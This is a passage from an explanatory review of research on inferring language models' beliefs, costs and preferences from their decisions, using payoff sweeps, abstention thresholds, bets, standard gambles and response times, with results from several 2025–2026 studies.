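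This may explain an odd result for diabetes, where GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% with the ordinary prompt but only 72% when the prompt included its own probability. In the sufficiency test for the same task, its decisions added nothing to the prediction of the true diagnosis, as expected if they hardly varied. A near-perfect score can be less informative than a lower score from a model that makes real distinctions between patients.

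Models' reports of how bad each outcome would be matched their decisions poorly. The decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning agreed with its reports less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. All the models overstated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive, compared with what their decisions implied.

Yamin and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't accurately describe their own goals. However, the prompt was "What do you think the relative costs should be", and one version framed this as advice for someone designing a decision-support system. A model could give a sincere opinion about the right costs and still use different ones in its own decisions, as many people do. Testing self-knowledge would require asking the model to predict its own decisions.

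The team also checked whether errors in the stated beliefs could distort the fitted costs. Random errors that shifted the beliefs by about 10% changed the median cost ratios under the ordinary prompt by at most 2.5%. Replacing one stated probability with the average of five changed these ratios by less than 2%. Neither check covers systematic errors, such as when a model always acts on twice the probability it states.

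### Supplying a probability changed more than the belief

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a model's decisions, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Yamin and colleagues tried this with two kinds of prompt, one that told the model which costs to apply and one that told it the true probability.

For each prompt, they predicted how much the model's decisions would improve. They chose a set of target costs and used the patients' true diagnoses to add up the costs of the model's errors and deferrals. They then calculated how far this total would fall if the prompt changed only what it was meant to change, and compared this prediction with the actual result. They also made alternative predictions using costs fitted to the decisions after the prompt.

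| What the prompt supplied | Correlation if only the intended part changes | Correlation with costs refitted after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to apply | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| The true probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

When models were told which costs to apply, the costs implied by their choices usually moved towards the target, though often not all the way and sometimes past it. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. A prediction that assumed full compliance was therefore only moderately accurate.

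The prediction failed completely for the true probability. If anything, the prompt helped slightly less in the cases where better beliefs should have helped most. The models also deferred less often after reading a probability, as if the penalty for deferring had risen relative to the penalty for making an error.

The higher correlations in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The refitted costs come from the same decisions whose effect they then predict, so some agreement is guaranteed. The correlations show that different costs can describe the new decisions, but not that the prompt changed what the model values.

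The problem is clearer with the prompts that stated the model's own probability. These prompts changed the implied costs substantially, although telling a model that the probability is 30% should change nothing if it already acts on a belief of 30%. One explanation is that the models' values, or at least their willingness to commit, depend on whether the prompt mentions a probability. The prompt said that the probability "has been estimated", so a model might treat the number as an expert's opinion and be more willing to rely on it.

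The model may also have based its original decisions on a probability other than the one it stated. One example is the model that acts on twice its stated probability and treats a false negative as 1.5 times as bad as a false positive. With the ordinary prompt, it diagnoses when its stated probability is above 20%, so its cost ratio seems to be 4. If the prompt supplies the stated probability and the model uses it as given, it diagnoses only above 40%. Its cost ratio then seems to drop to 1.5, although its values are the same and only the probability it acts on has changed.

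The wording of the question could have contributed too. A model counted as deferring if it answered "No" when asked whether it could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition. A probability in the prompt practically answers that question, so a model might stop answering "No" without any change in how heavily it weighs the harm of a delay. Offering "order further tests" as a third option and stating its consequences would measure that weight more directly.

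Suppose a model chooses malaria 60% of the time, and adding "there is a 54% chance that the money will be well spent" raises this to 90%. Uncertainty about the facts may have caused the split, but the added sentence might instead have made the model more decisive in general. To test this, a researcher should check whether the model also becomes more decisive when the sentence repeats a probability that the model has already stated.

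An experiment that changes only the payoffs doesn't need to put a probability in the prompt, but mentioning payoffs can change the model's belief. When Yamin and colleagues included costs in the question about probability, Llama's answers typically differed by 0.22 from its answers without costs, compared with 0.10 between repetitions of the same prompt. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 0.11 and 0.09, so the belief it reported hardly depended on the costs.

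## What happens when the evidence stays fixed and only the payoffs change?

Suppose a model reads a description of a malaria programme and has to decide whether to fund it. Funding a programme that fails wastes the money, and rejecting one that would have succeeded loses the benefit. An experimenter can state how large each loss is and vary those losses from prompt to prompt while keeping the description the same. If the model's estimate of the programme's chance of success also stays the same, the losses at which its decision switches show what that estimate is.

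Let p be the model's probability that the programme will succeed. The costs work as they did for medical diagnoses: $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive, here funding a failure, and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, here rejecting a success. Funding is at least as good when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}$, which means that

$$p \ge p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, built an experiment on this rule with five pairs of costs. A model with a belief of 0.6 should respond to them as follows:

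| $c_{FP}$ | $c_{FN}$ | Threshold $p^*$ | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 4.0 | 0.6 | Hold back |
| 10 | 2 | 0.833 | 4.0 | 1.2 | Hold back |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Act |
| 2 | 10 | 0.167 | 0.8 | 6.0 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.4 | 6.0 | Act |

Any belief between 0.5 and 0.833 gives the same five decisions, so these costs can only place the belief within a range. More pairs of costs would narrow that range. Costs of 13 and 7 put the threshold at 0.65, and costs of 11 and 9 put it at 0.55. A model that holds back at the first pair and acts at the second must have a belief between 0.55 and 0.65.

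### Belief and noise on one curve

A real model's decisions also contain noise. If C is the sum of the two costs, the expected cost of holding back exceeds that of acting by $C(p-p^*)$. With the usual logit noise of size s, the share of answers that act is

$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C(p-p^*)/s}}$$

If the experimenter keeps C constant and changes only the ratio of the costs, the share passes 50% where the threshold equals the belief, and the steepness of the curve at that point reveals the noise. The three models below all act 60% of the time when the two mistakes are equally costly:

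| Belief | C/s | Share acting at a threshold of 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | Threshold where the share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 40.5 | Over 99.9% | 60% | Under 0.1% | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 4.05 | 77% | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 1.01 | 65% | 60% | 55% | 0.90 |

A model that chooses an option 60% of the time under one set of payoffs could have an almost even belief and choose precisely, or be nearly certain and choose very noisily. Varying the payoffs while keeping the evidence fixed can distinguish the two, as long as the models apply the payoffs correctly.

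The curve can also have a gentle slope because the model's belief changes between answers. As before, raising the stakes helps to distinguish this from fixed noise. Multiplying both costs by ten makes the curve ten times steeper if fixed noise flattened it, but not if a changing belief did.

However, larger stakes can also make models more averse to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models give up to avoid risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the amount rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral towards risk at $10 but gave up about 8% at the highest stakes. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral at all stakes.

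Suppose a model will give up 15% of a gamble's expected value for certainty, and it has to choose between a sure payment and a larger one that depends on an event. If its belief in the event is 0.6, it will switch at the same payoffs as a risk-neutral model with a belief of 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, so an estimate that ignores risk aversion will be too low. With insurance the estimate will be too high, because a cautious model buys protection more readily than a risk-neutral one with the same belief. Comparing the two kinds of offer could therefore reveal risk aversion that would be mistaken for a difference in belief if only one kind were used.

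### Twenty datasets and eight ways to describe a payoff

Yamin and colleagues took 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam. They turned ten rows from each into short descriptions, which gave 200 cases. One case describes a 27-year-old student without a scholarship who passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second. The event in question is the student dropping out.

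Each model first read a description and gave a probability, in a conversation that mentioned no actions or payoffs. It did this five times, and the average is its reference belief. In a new conversation, it read the same description with a decision attached and reported both a probability and a choice. In one version, the model acts as an academic adviser. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out, so the model should offer support if it assigns a probability above 9.1% to the student dropping out. The prompts do not include this threshold.

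The researchers described every pair of costs in eight ways. Two offer protection against the event, two offer a bet or contract on it, and two offer a choice between a sure payment and one that depends on the event. The last two give no amounts, only how much worse one mistake is than the other, or how much more one correct decision earns. With 200 cases, five pairs of costs, eight descriptions and two repetitions, each model answered 16,000 decision prompts per prompting style.

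The six models were three versions of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, all small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Yamin and colleagues chose them because many organisations need a model that runs on their own hardware.

### Separating a changed belief from a bad decision

A model with a reference belief of 0.6 should hold back when the penalty is 10 for wrongly acting and 1 for wrongly holding back. If it acts, it may still report 0.6 but fail to apply the penalties, or it may now report 0.95, in which case acting is correct given its new belief. Yamin and colleagues measure these two failures separately.

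Belief distortion is the average absolute difference between the reference belief and the probability that the model reports with its decision. Some difference would appear even if payoffs had no effect, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. If $\sigma_C$ is the spread of a probability reported with a decision and $\sigma_A$ the spread of one reported without, sampling noise alone gives an average difference of about

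$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

The 5 is there because the reference belief averages five answers. The researchers then remove the floor by subtracting squares, since independent sources of variation add that way:

$$\text{excess} = \sqrt{\text{distortion}^2 - \text{floor}^2}$$

If both spreads are 0.1, the floor is 0.087, and a measured distortion of 0.20 leaves an excess of 0.18. Yamin and colleagues treat the floor as a reference point rather than an exact correction.

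Their measure of bad decisions is the percentage of decisions that contradict the probability given in the same answer. A decision counts as wrong whenever a risk-neutral agent would have chosen differently, so the measure would penalise the cautious frontier models for being risk-averse. This probably matters less here, because the small models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* were close to risk-neutral.

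When the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just reported. Random choices would contradict it half the time. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models. These three evidently could apply the payoffs, and failed mainly when they couldn't write out their reasoning. For the smaller models the rate stayed between 15% and 50%, even with a worked example in the prompt.

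Beliefs also moved. The excess distortion was 0.16 to 0.24 for direct answers, and 0.10 to 0.27 with reasoning or a worked example. A shift of 0.2 could lower a belief from 0.6 to 0.4, reversing the right decision when the costs are equal.

Some of this movement may be reasonable, because payoffs can be evidence. If a bookmaker offers to pay 1,000 on a stake of 100, they presumably think the event is unlikely, and a sensible gambler might lower their own estimate. An insurance premium can be evidence in the same way. The descriptions that state only how bad one mistake is relative to another contain no price, so a model that was only learning from prices should keep its belief steady in those cases.

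### Training models to keep the belief and apply the costs

Yamin and colleagues next trained the models on examples of the correct procedure. The target answer repeated the model's own reference belief and gave the decision that follows from it, so the training taught consistency rather than better forecasts. They kept five datasets out of the training and trained each model eight times, leaving out two of the eight descriptions each time.

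Training on direct answers reduced contradictory decisions for every model. The improvement carried over almost completely to new subjects, but less well to new descriptions. When training left out both descriptions of one kind, such as both bets, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated belief. Training with written reasoning brought the rate below 2% for the three strongest models on descriptions included in training. But on kinds of description left out of training, three of the six models did worse than they had before training when prompted to reason.

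Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. Training on direct answers cut the excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12. New descriptions of the payoffs raised it by at most 0.02, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. A researcher should therefore check a model's decisions on several descriptions of the payoffs, and its beliefs on the subject they care about.

(The training improves a model that has to make decisions, but it is no help in finding out what the original model believed, since the trained model has learned a procedure that the original lacked.)

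In a further test, the researchers withheld one or both costs in half the cases and replaced them with irrelevant text of similar length, such as a sentence saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The model had to report which costs were missing, if any, and to decide only if it had both. Before training, the models' direct answers were right about what, if anything, was missing in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%, so the models must often have reported missing costs when the prompt was complete. This matters for any questionnaire that lets a model blame missing information, because the complaint may be false.

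After training on direct answers, the smallest Gemma model correctly judged whether costs were missing 85% of the time, and the others did so at least 93% of the time. They still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of cases where none were missing. In another setup, one trained model checked for missing costs and passed complete cases to a second model trained only on decisions. This combination was the most accurate for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases entirely right.

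### Penalties for wrong answers

The same test works with exam questions, where the model decides whether to answer instead of whether to act. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). The penalty λ ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the threshold ranged from 9% to 99%.

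The models barely reacted as the penalty rose, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they kept answering almost everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so distorted beliefs can't explain their failure to adjust. The table shows average scores for five of the ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues scaled the scores to the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

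| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score | Score if the rule made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The last column shows the scores when Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence themselves. Every score improved, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models did not use in their decisions. The scores remained negative because the models were also overconfident. Overconfidence can make a model look consistent, since a model that always claimed to be certain and always answered would fit the rule perfectly. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash has the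 best consistency in the table and the worst score.

Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Their training is one plausible reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model that has learned from many tests with no penalty for wrong answers may keep guessing when a prompt adds one. Wang and colleagues also note that the confidence behind a decision may differ from the confidence the model states.

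### Thresholds in plain numbers

With a penalty of 10, the model has to work out that it needs 91% confidence to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) removed this step by stating the threshold. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, which they corrected to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions, telling it to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

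GPT-4o did respond to the threshold, and its earlier confidence helped to predict when it would abstain. But it didn't switch where the two were equal. In the fitted model, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain is

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switches from answering to abstaining at a threshold of about 46%. A researcher who saw only the decisions and assumed that GPT-4o followed the instruction exactly would infer a confidence of 46% instead of 80%. The switch was also very gradual, as the threshold had to rise by about 86 percentage points to take the abstention rate from 20% to 80%.

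The multiplier ranged from 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B to 1.80 for GPT-4o, and only DeepSeek's was close to 1, at 1.05. The prompt's wording also mattered. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 almost never abstained until the threshold was very high, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how payoffs and prompt wording affect abstention in 12 versions of small open models. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by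 less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't by itself show that models are responding to the threshold.

Without the added line, the models sometimes abstained on a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. This happened for 13.5% of questions on average, and for 40% with one model. A model that follows the rule and has a fixed belief cannot produce that pattern.

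Moon then told each model the probability that its own answer was correct. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, so they could evidently compare the two numbers in the prompt to some extent. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about three percentage points.

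Frontier models seem to do better, though not well. According to Moon, Kalai's group later tested four of them with stated thresholds. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by always abstaining. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the flat responses to penalties may not describe the best models now in use.

### Bets against a stated belief

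Bets can reveal a belief with fewer questions, because their size is informative as well as their direction. Suppose a market gives an event probability m, and an agent with $100 believes the probability is p, which is higher than m. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it should bet the fraction

$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of its money on the event. For a fair coin with a market probability of 25% for heads, the best bet is a third of the money. Working backwards, a bet of $18.30 at a market probability of 45.4% reveals a belief of 55.4%. An agent whose utility is simply its wealth should bet everything on the side that the market undervalues, so its bet reveals only whether p is above or below m.

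In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) first checked that models could bet correctly on a coin. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly under both kinds of utility, and of the seven models tested, only Gemma 2 ever chose the wrong side. The researchers then took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked each model for its belief, and separately had it bet against the site's odds.

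At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its stated belief favoured, and the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more often than not. But a model usually took the same side whether the prompt described linear or logarithmic utility, with a correlation of about 0.9. Random noise in the choice of side would have made the two sets of bets disagree much more.

Learning from the market doesn't easily explain these results. If a model believes an event has a 30% chance and moves part of the way towards market odds of 45%, it should still bet against the event. It would have to move past 45% to change sides. Beliefs very close to the odds could flip more easily, and counting only the direction of the bets gives those cases the same weight as large disagreements.

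Differences between the prompts may matter more. For one measure of belief, the models had to answer "T" or "F" immediately, while the betting prompt let them reason first, so they may have reached a different belief by the time they bet. The example in the published betting prompt also shows only a bet on "Yes", which could have made models more likely to bet "Yes" whatever they believed. Pal and colleagues consider it plausible that the usual methods fail to measure the belief a model acts on, or that a model has no fixed belief to measure.

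Bets can be informative even if they don't match stated beliefs. In a small pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models stake a fictional currency on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those with tiny stakes were much less reliable. The pilot compared bets with whether the answers were correct, while Pal and colleagues compared bets with stated confidence, so both results could hold for the same model. It might bet sensibly using information that its stated probability leaves out.

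### How a moving belief distorts the curve

The small Gemma and Qwen models showed that a model's belief can change even when the description stays fixed. The effect on a payoff sweep depends on how the belief moves. Suppose a model's belief is 0.6 without payoffs, and each set of payoffs pulls it a third of the way towards the threshold, as prices might. The belief then equals the threshold only when the threshold is 0.6, so the sweep still finds the right belief. But the gap between belief and threshold is always a third smaller than if the belief had stayed at 0.6, which makes the model look 1.5 times as noisy as it is.

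A model might instead exaggerate the risk of whichever mistake carries the larger penalty. Suppose its belief is 0.6 when the penalties are equal, and rises by 0.03 for every 0.1 that the threshold falls. It would switch at a threshold of 0.58, and the curve would be 1.3 times as steep, so the model would look more precise than it is. Both models would have distorted beliefs, but their decisions alone would look like those of a model with a steady belief and a different amount of noise.

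Asking the model for its probability again once the payoffs are in the prompt can show whether the probability has shifted, but the new answer is a poor substitute for the original belief. When Kumaran and colleagues used the confidence they measured alongside the decision, it predicted abstention almost completely, and the threshold added little to the prediction. They conclude that this confidence already reflected the instruction. Researchers should therefore measure the belief in a separate conversation, before any payoff appears.

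Stronger models may need less correction. In the medical study by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5's probabilities hardly changed when the prompt stated a penalty for inaccurate estimates. But such a penalty gives a model less reason to shift its belief than a description of what a wrong decision would do to a patient.

### Whose payoffs are they?

Even a perfect sweep measures only how well a model applies payoffs that someone else has chosen. Suppose a foundation tells two models to score a wasted malaria grant as −10 and a missed opportunity as −1. One model has a strong preference for reducing malaria and the other has none. If both follow the instructions and have the same belief about whether the grant would be wasted, they will switch at the same point, and their curves will be identical however the foundation changes the payoffs. The sweep can explain why a model funds the programme 60%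 of the time under the foundation's payoffs, but it can't show how strongly the model would favour the programme if the decision were its own.

A model that departs from the given payoffs may be adding values of its own, but the sweep can't establish this. GPT-4o's switch at a threshold of 46%, with 80% confidence, would make sense if it treated a wrong answer as between four and five times as bad as the instruction implied. Kumaran and colleagues similarly suggest that models have implicit penalties for errors and for unnecessary abstentions. But the same formula puts the switch at about 10% when confidence is 60%, which would require treating a wrong answer as about 13 times as bad, so no single extra penalty for errors fits both cases. GPT-4o could also be acting on a lower confidence than the researchers measured. Choices alone are hard to interpret because they depend on both beliefs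 and values.

The prompts with a missing cost come closer to showing what a model values, although Yamin and colleagues designed them to test something else. Suppose a model puts the student's chance of dropping out at 30%, and the prompt gives the cost of failing to help as 1,000 but omits the cost of unnecessary support. If the model offers support anyway, it is acting as if that cost is below 0.3 × 1,000 / 0.7, or about 430. The benchmark counts this decision as an error, because a model working for someone else shouldn't invent their costs. The implied cost may reflect the model's own judgement of how bad it is to help a student who would have managed alone, or only its guess at what a university would pay.

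## How can the strength of a model's own preference be measured with beliefs held fixed?

An experiment that supplies the payoffs does not measure the model's own preferences. A researcher can instead supply the probabilities and leave the model to value the outcomes, as in Anscombe and Aumann's method with roulette wheels. The usual version for people is called the standard gamble.

### Measuring an outcome in probabilities

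The method needs two reference outcomes, one better than both options and one worse. For the two grants, the best outcome could be that both programmes receive $1 million, with a utility of 1, and the worst that neither receives anything, with a utility of 0. The researcher offers the model a choice between the malaria grant for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The value of p at which the model has no preference between them is the grant's probability equivalent, which equals its utility on this scale. The strength of the preference between the two grants is the difference between their probability equivalents, expressed as a fraction of the utility difference between funding both programmes and funding neither.

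Suppose two models each pick malaria over school meals 60% of the time. The first has equivalents of 0.62 for malaria and 0.60 for school meals, so its preference is slight. The second has equivalents of 0.90 and 0.30, a gap 30 times as large, so uncertainty or noise must be keeping it from picking malaria more often.

Choices between grants and lotteries are noisy too, so the researcher looks for the odds at which the model's answers split evenly. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) fits a logit curve to people's choices, because a common version of the gamble gives one number per item and no estimate of its error. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) also allows for error, and narrows the possible utility functions by assuming that utility rises with money at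 a diminishing rate. Unlike amounts of money, malaria grants and school meals have no natural order, so a researcher would need more answers from the model.

The full curve is more informative than the point where it crosses 50%. All four models below pick malaria over school meals 60% of the time. The table shows how often each picks the malaria grant over the lottery.

| Model | Lottery with a 10% chance of the best outcome | 40% | 80% | 95% |
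|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalents of 0.62 and 0.60, little noise | 100% | 99% | 3% | 0% |
| Equivalents of 0.90 and 0.30, heavy noise on every choice | 63% | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Equivalents of 0.90 and 0.30, random answers 80% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Values that change between answers | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The last model values malaria at 0.90 and school meals at 0.30 in 60% of its answers, and reverses these values in the other 40%. Its curves cross 50% at 0.90 and 0.30, a gap of 0.60, but the average gap across its answers is only 0.12. The long flat stretch between the two crossings is a sign that no single number describes the model's valuation. An incomplete preference could produce the same stretch, because a model with one may not respond to a small improvement in the lottery's odds.

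Heavy noise also increases the number of answers needed. To find malaria's equivalent with a standard error of 0.05, a researcher would need about 3,500 answers near the crossing point from the model in the second row, but about four from the model in the first.

A model could also have steep curves and equivalents far apart, and still split its choices between the two grants. Helzner assumes that an agent is equally sensitive to expected utility whether or not a choice comes with stated odds. If so, a model as precise as the one in the first row, with a gap of 0.60, would practically never pick school meals. A 60/40 split would suggest a problem with the direct comparison. For example, the two programmes may be hard to compare, or the model may read the wording differently when they appear together.

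If the options' equivalents are far apart and each option has a single clear crossing, a weak preference can't explain a split in the model's choices. If the equivalents are close together and the curves are steep, we can rule out a strong preference hidden by noise.

### What the stated odds leave open

These conclusions depend on the model accepting the stated odds. Economists often describe people's departures from stated odds with a weighting function such as

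$$w(p) = e^{-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}$$

which leaves every probability unchanged when α and β are both 1. If α is 0.65 and β is 1, a model treats a 90% chance as 79% and a 30% chance as 32%. Equivalents of 0.90 and 0.30 then stand for utilities of 0.79 and 0.32. The gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.47, which is still far larger than the gap in the other case.

The measurement works only if the model also maximises expected utility. If it likes certainty for its own sake, it will accept the lottery only at high odds, and the equivalents of both grants will be too high. A researcher can check for this by making both options risky. If the malaria grant has an equivalent of 0.62, the model should value a 50% chance of that grant, and otherwise nothing, as much as a 31% chance of funding both programmes.

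The model must also interpret each outcome the same way in every comparison. If "receives $1 million" means a single payment when compared with the school meals but a yearly payment when compared with the lottery, the equivalent is for a different outcome than the one in the original choice.

A model that meets all these conditions still has beliefs about what the grants will achieve. Suppose it values a well-spent malaria grant at 0.90 and a wasted one at 0.10, and thinks there is a 65% chance that the money will be well spent. The equivalent is 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.62. If the school meals are certain to be worth 0.60, malaria is ahead by 0.02. If the model learned whether the malaria money would be well spent, malaria would be either ahead by 0.30 or behind by 0.50. A lottery that states the chance of receiving the grant doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the model still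 has to estimate what the grant would achieve.

The descriptions must therefore state the results, for example that a single payment prevents 200 deaths or gives 10,000 children an extra year at school. The reference outcomes need the same detail. If malaria's equivalent moves from 0.62 to 0.90 when the prompt adds that the money will be well spent, factual uncertainty was keeping the gap small. If the equivalents stay close together when the prompt gives all the facts, missing facts can't explain the small gap. The model could still be unsure about its values, because an agent that averages over two moral views also has a single equivalent.

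### Do models act on stated odds?

Mazeika and colleagues tested models on lotteries with explicit odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as they did for ordinary outcomes, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. The mean error fell as models became more capable.

This result supports treating the fitted utilities as more than a ranking. Suppose three outcomes are really worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to a model, but their fitted utilities are 0, 0.8 and 1. An even chance of the best or worst outcome is as good as the middle one, so the fitted utility of that gamble would also be 0.8, whereas the average of the best and worst outcomes' fitted utilities would be 0.5. Small errors are therefore evidence against large distortions of this kind. But the trend may partly reflect noisier choices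 in weaker models, and an average error is weak evidence about any one pair.

The team used lotteries to check its utilities, but measured how models discount the future with a matching method. Each model chose between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months, and a curve fitted to its choices gave the later sum it valued as much as the immediate one. Some models gave no consistent curve, so the team left them out of the main analysis. The same method would work with odds in place of delays.

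In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices met completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, four conditions that together guarantee an expected-utility representation. Models that reasoned before answering met these conditions more often than models that didn't. The researchers then gave Qwen3-4B, a small model with reasoning enabled, choices between a sure sum and a stated chance of a larger one. Its choices switched sharply where the expected sums were equal. The weights it gave to probabilities were close to the stated odds, and its utility rose almost in proportion to the money.

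This is encouraging for the use of lotteries, although a model can do well on such questions by treating them as arithmetic. It can multiply a probability by a sum of dollars without any view about what the dollars are worth, but no similar formula exists for saved lives and school years. Risk attitudes also vary with the model and format. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse when they had to answer with a single letter.

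Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 strongly favoured a known 50% chance of winning over an unknown one. A vaguely described grant might lose to a precise lottery for the same reason, which would make its equivalent too low. They also found that the model never gambled when the prompt asked it to simulate even mild fear. Adding details about dying children to complete the descriptions could therefore change the model's attitude to risk while settling its beliefs. The check with two risky options would help to detect this.

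*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) estimates risk preference, loss aversion, probability weighting and decisiveness separately, rather than combining these influences in one number, using the choices of language models and 360 people. With enough varied lotteries, such a fit can show whether a model splits its choices because the options are close in value or because it is generally indecisive.

### What the speed of a choice can add

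Researchers can also learn about preference strength from response times, which they can record while collecting ordinary choices. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the problem that choice shares alone give no information about average utilities without assumptions about the noise.

In the 2018 working paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person whose attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next. Offered a sure payment of 1 or a 5% chance of 20, the person takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble's utility is higher on average by about 0.05. The utility gap is at most 0.83 when the person favours the sure payment but can reach 2.31 when they favour the gamble. A researcher who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

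The solution uses a regularity from psychology, that people answer faster when the difference between the options is larger. For example, they take longer to say which of two numbers is greater when the numbers are close. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the utility gap a person perceives at the moment of choice determines both the answer and its speed. Let p be the share of choices that pick x, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the fractions of x choices and y choices made by time t. They prove that x has at least as high an average utility as y if

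$$(1-p)\,F_y(t) \le p\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

In other words, at every time limit, at least as many of the answers given so far must be for x as for y. Suppose a person picks malaria over school meals in 600 of 1,000 answers. If malaria is ahead at every time limit, the person prefers it on average, whatever the shape of the noise. If school meals are ahead among the fastest answers, the test is inconclusive. In the example with the gamble, the fastest answers would all be for the gamble, so the test would not support the mistaken conclusion that the person prefers the sure payment.

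If noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. When the true gap is v, the perceived gap is as likely to be above 2v as below 0, and each has probability 1 − p. Perceived gaps above 2v produce the fastest choices of the preferred option, which are a fraction (1 − p)/p of all choices of that option. The time by which that fraction of the choices has been made is therefore the response time for a gap of exactly 2v, and a shorter time means a larger v.

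For a 60% share, the fraction is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Suppose a person picks malaria over school meals 60% of the time, and over a library equally often. If the person makes two thirds of the malaria choices within four seconds against school meals and within three against the library, the preference for malaria is stronger over the library than over school meals. The times show which preference is stronger, but not how strong either one is.

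So response times can rule out that lopsided noise has reversed the apparent preference, and they can show that two equal splits reflect different preference strengths. They can't show why a choice was difficult, because a person may be slow when facts are missing, when the wording is confusing or when their values conflict.

### Could reasoning length replace response time?

When a language model answers with a single letter, the time it takes depends on the length of the prompt and the speed of the hardware, not on how close the options are. Buchanan and Foster compare this format to fast, intuitive judgement in people rather than step-by-step deliberation. For a model that reasons before answering, the number of tokens it writes before choosing an option is a more plausible substitute for response time.

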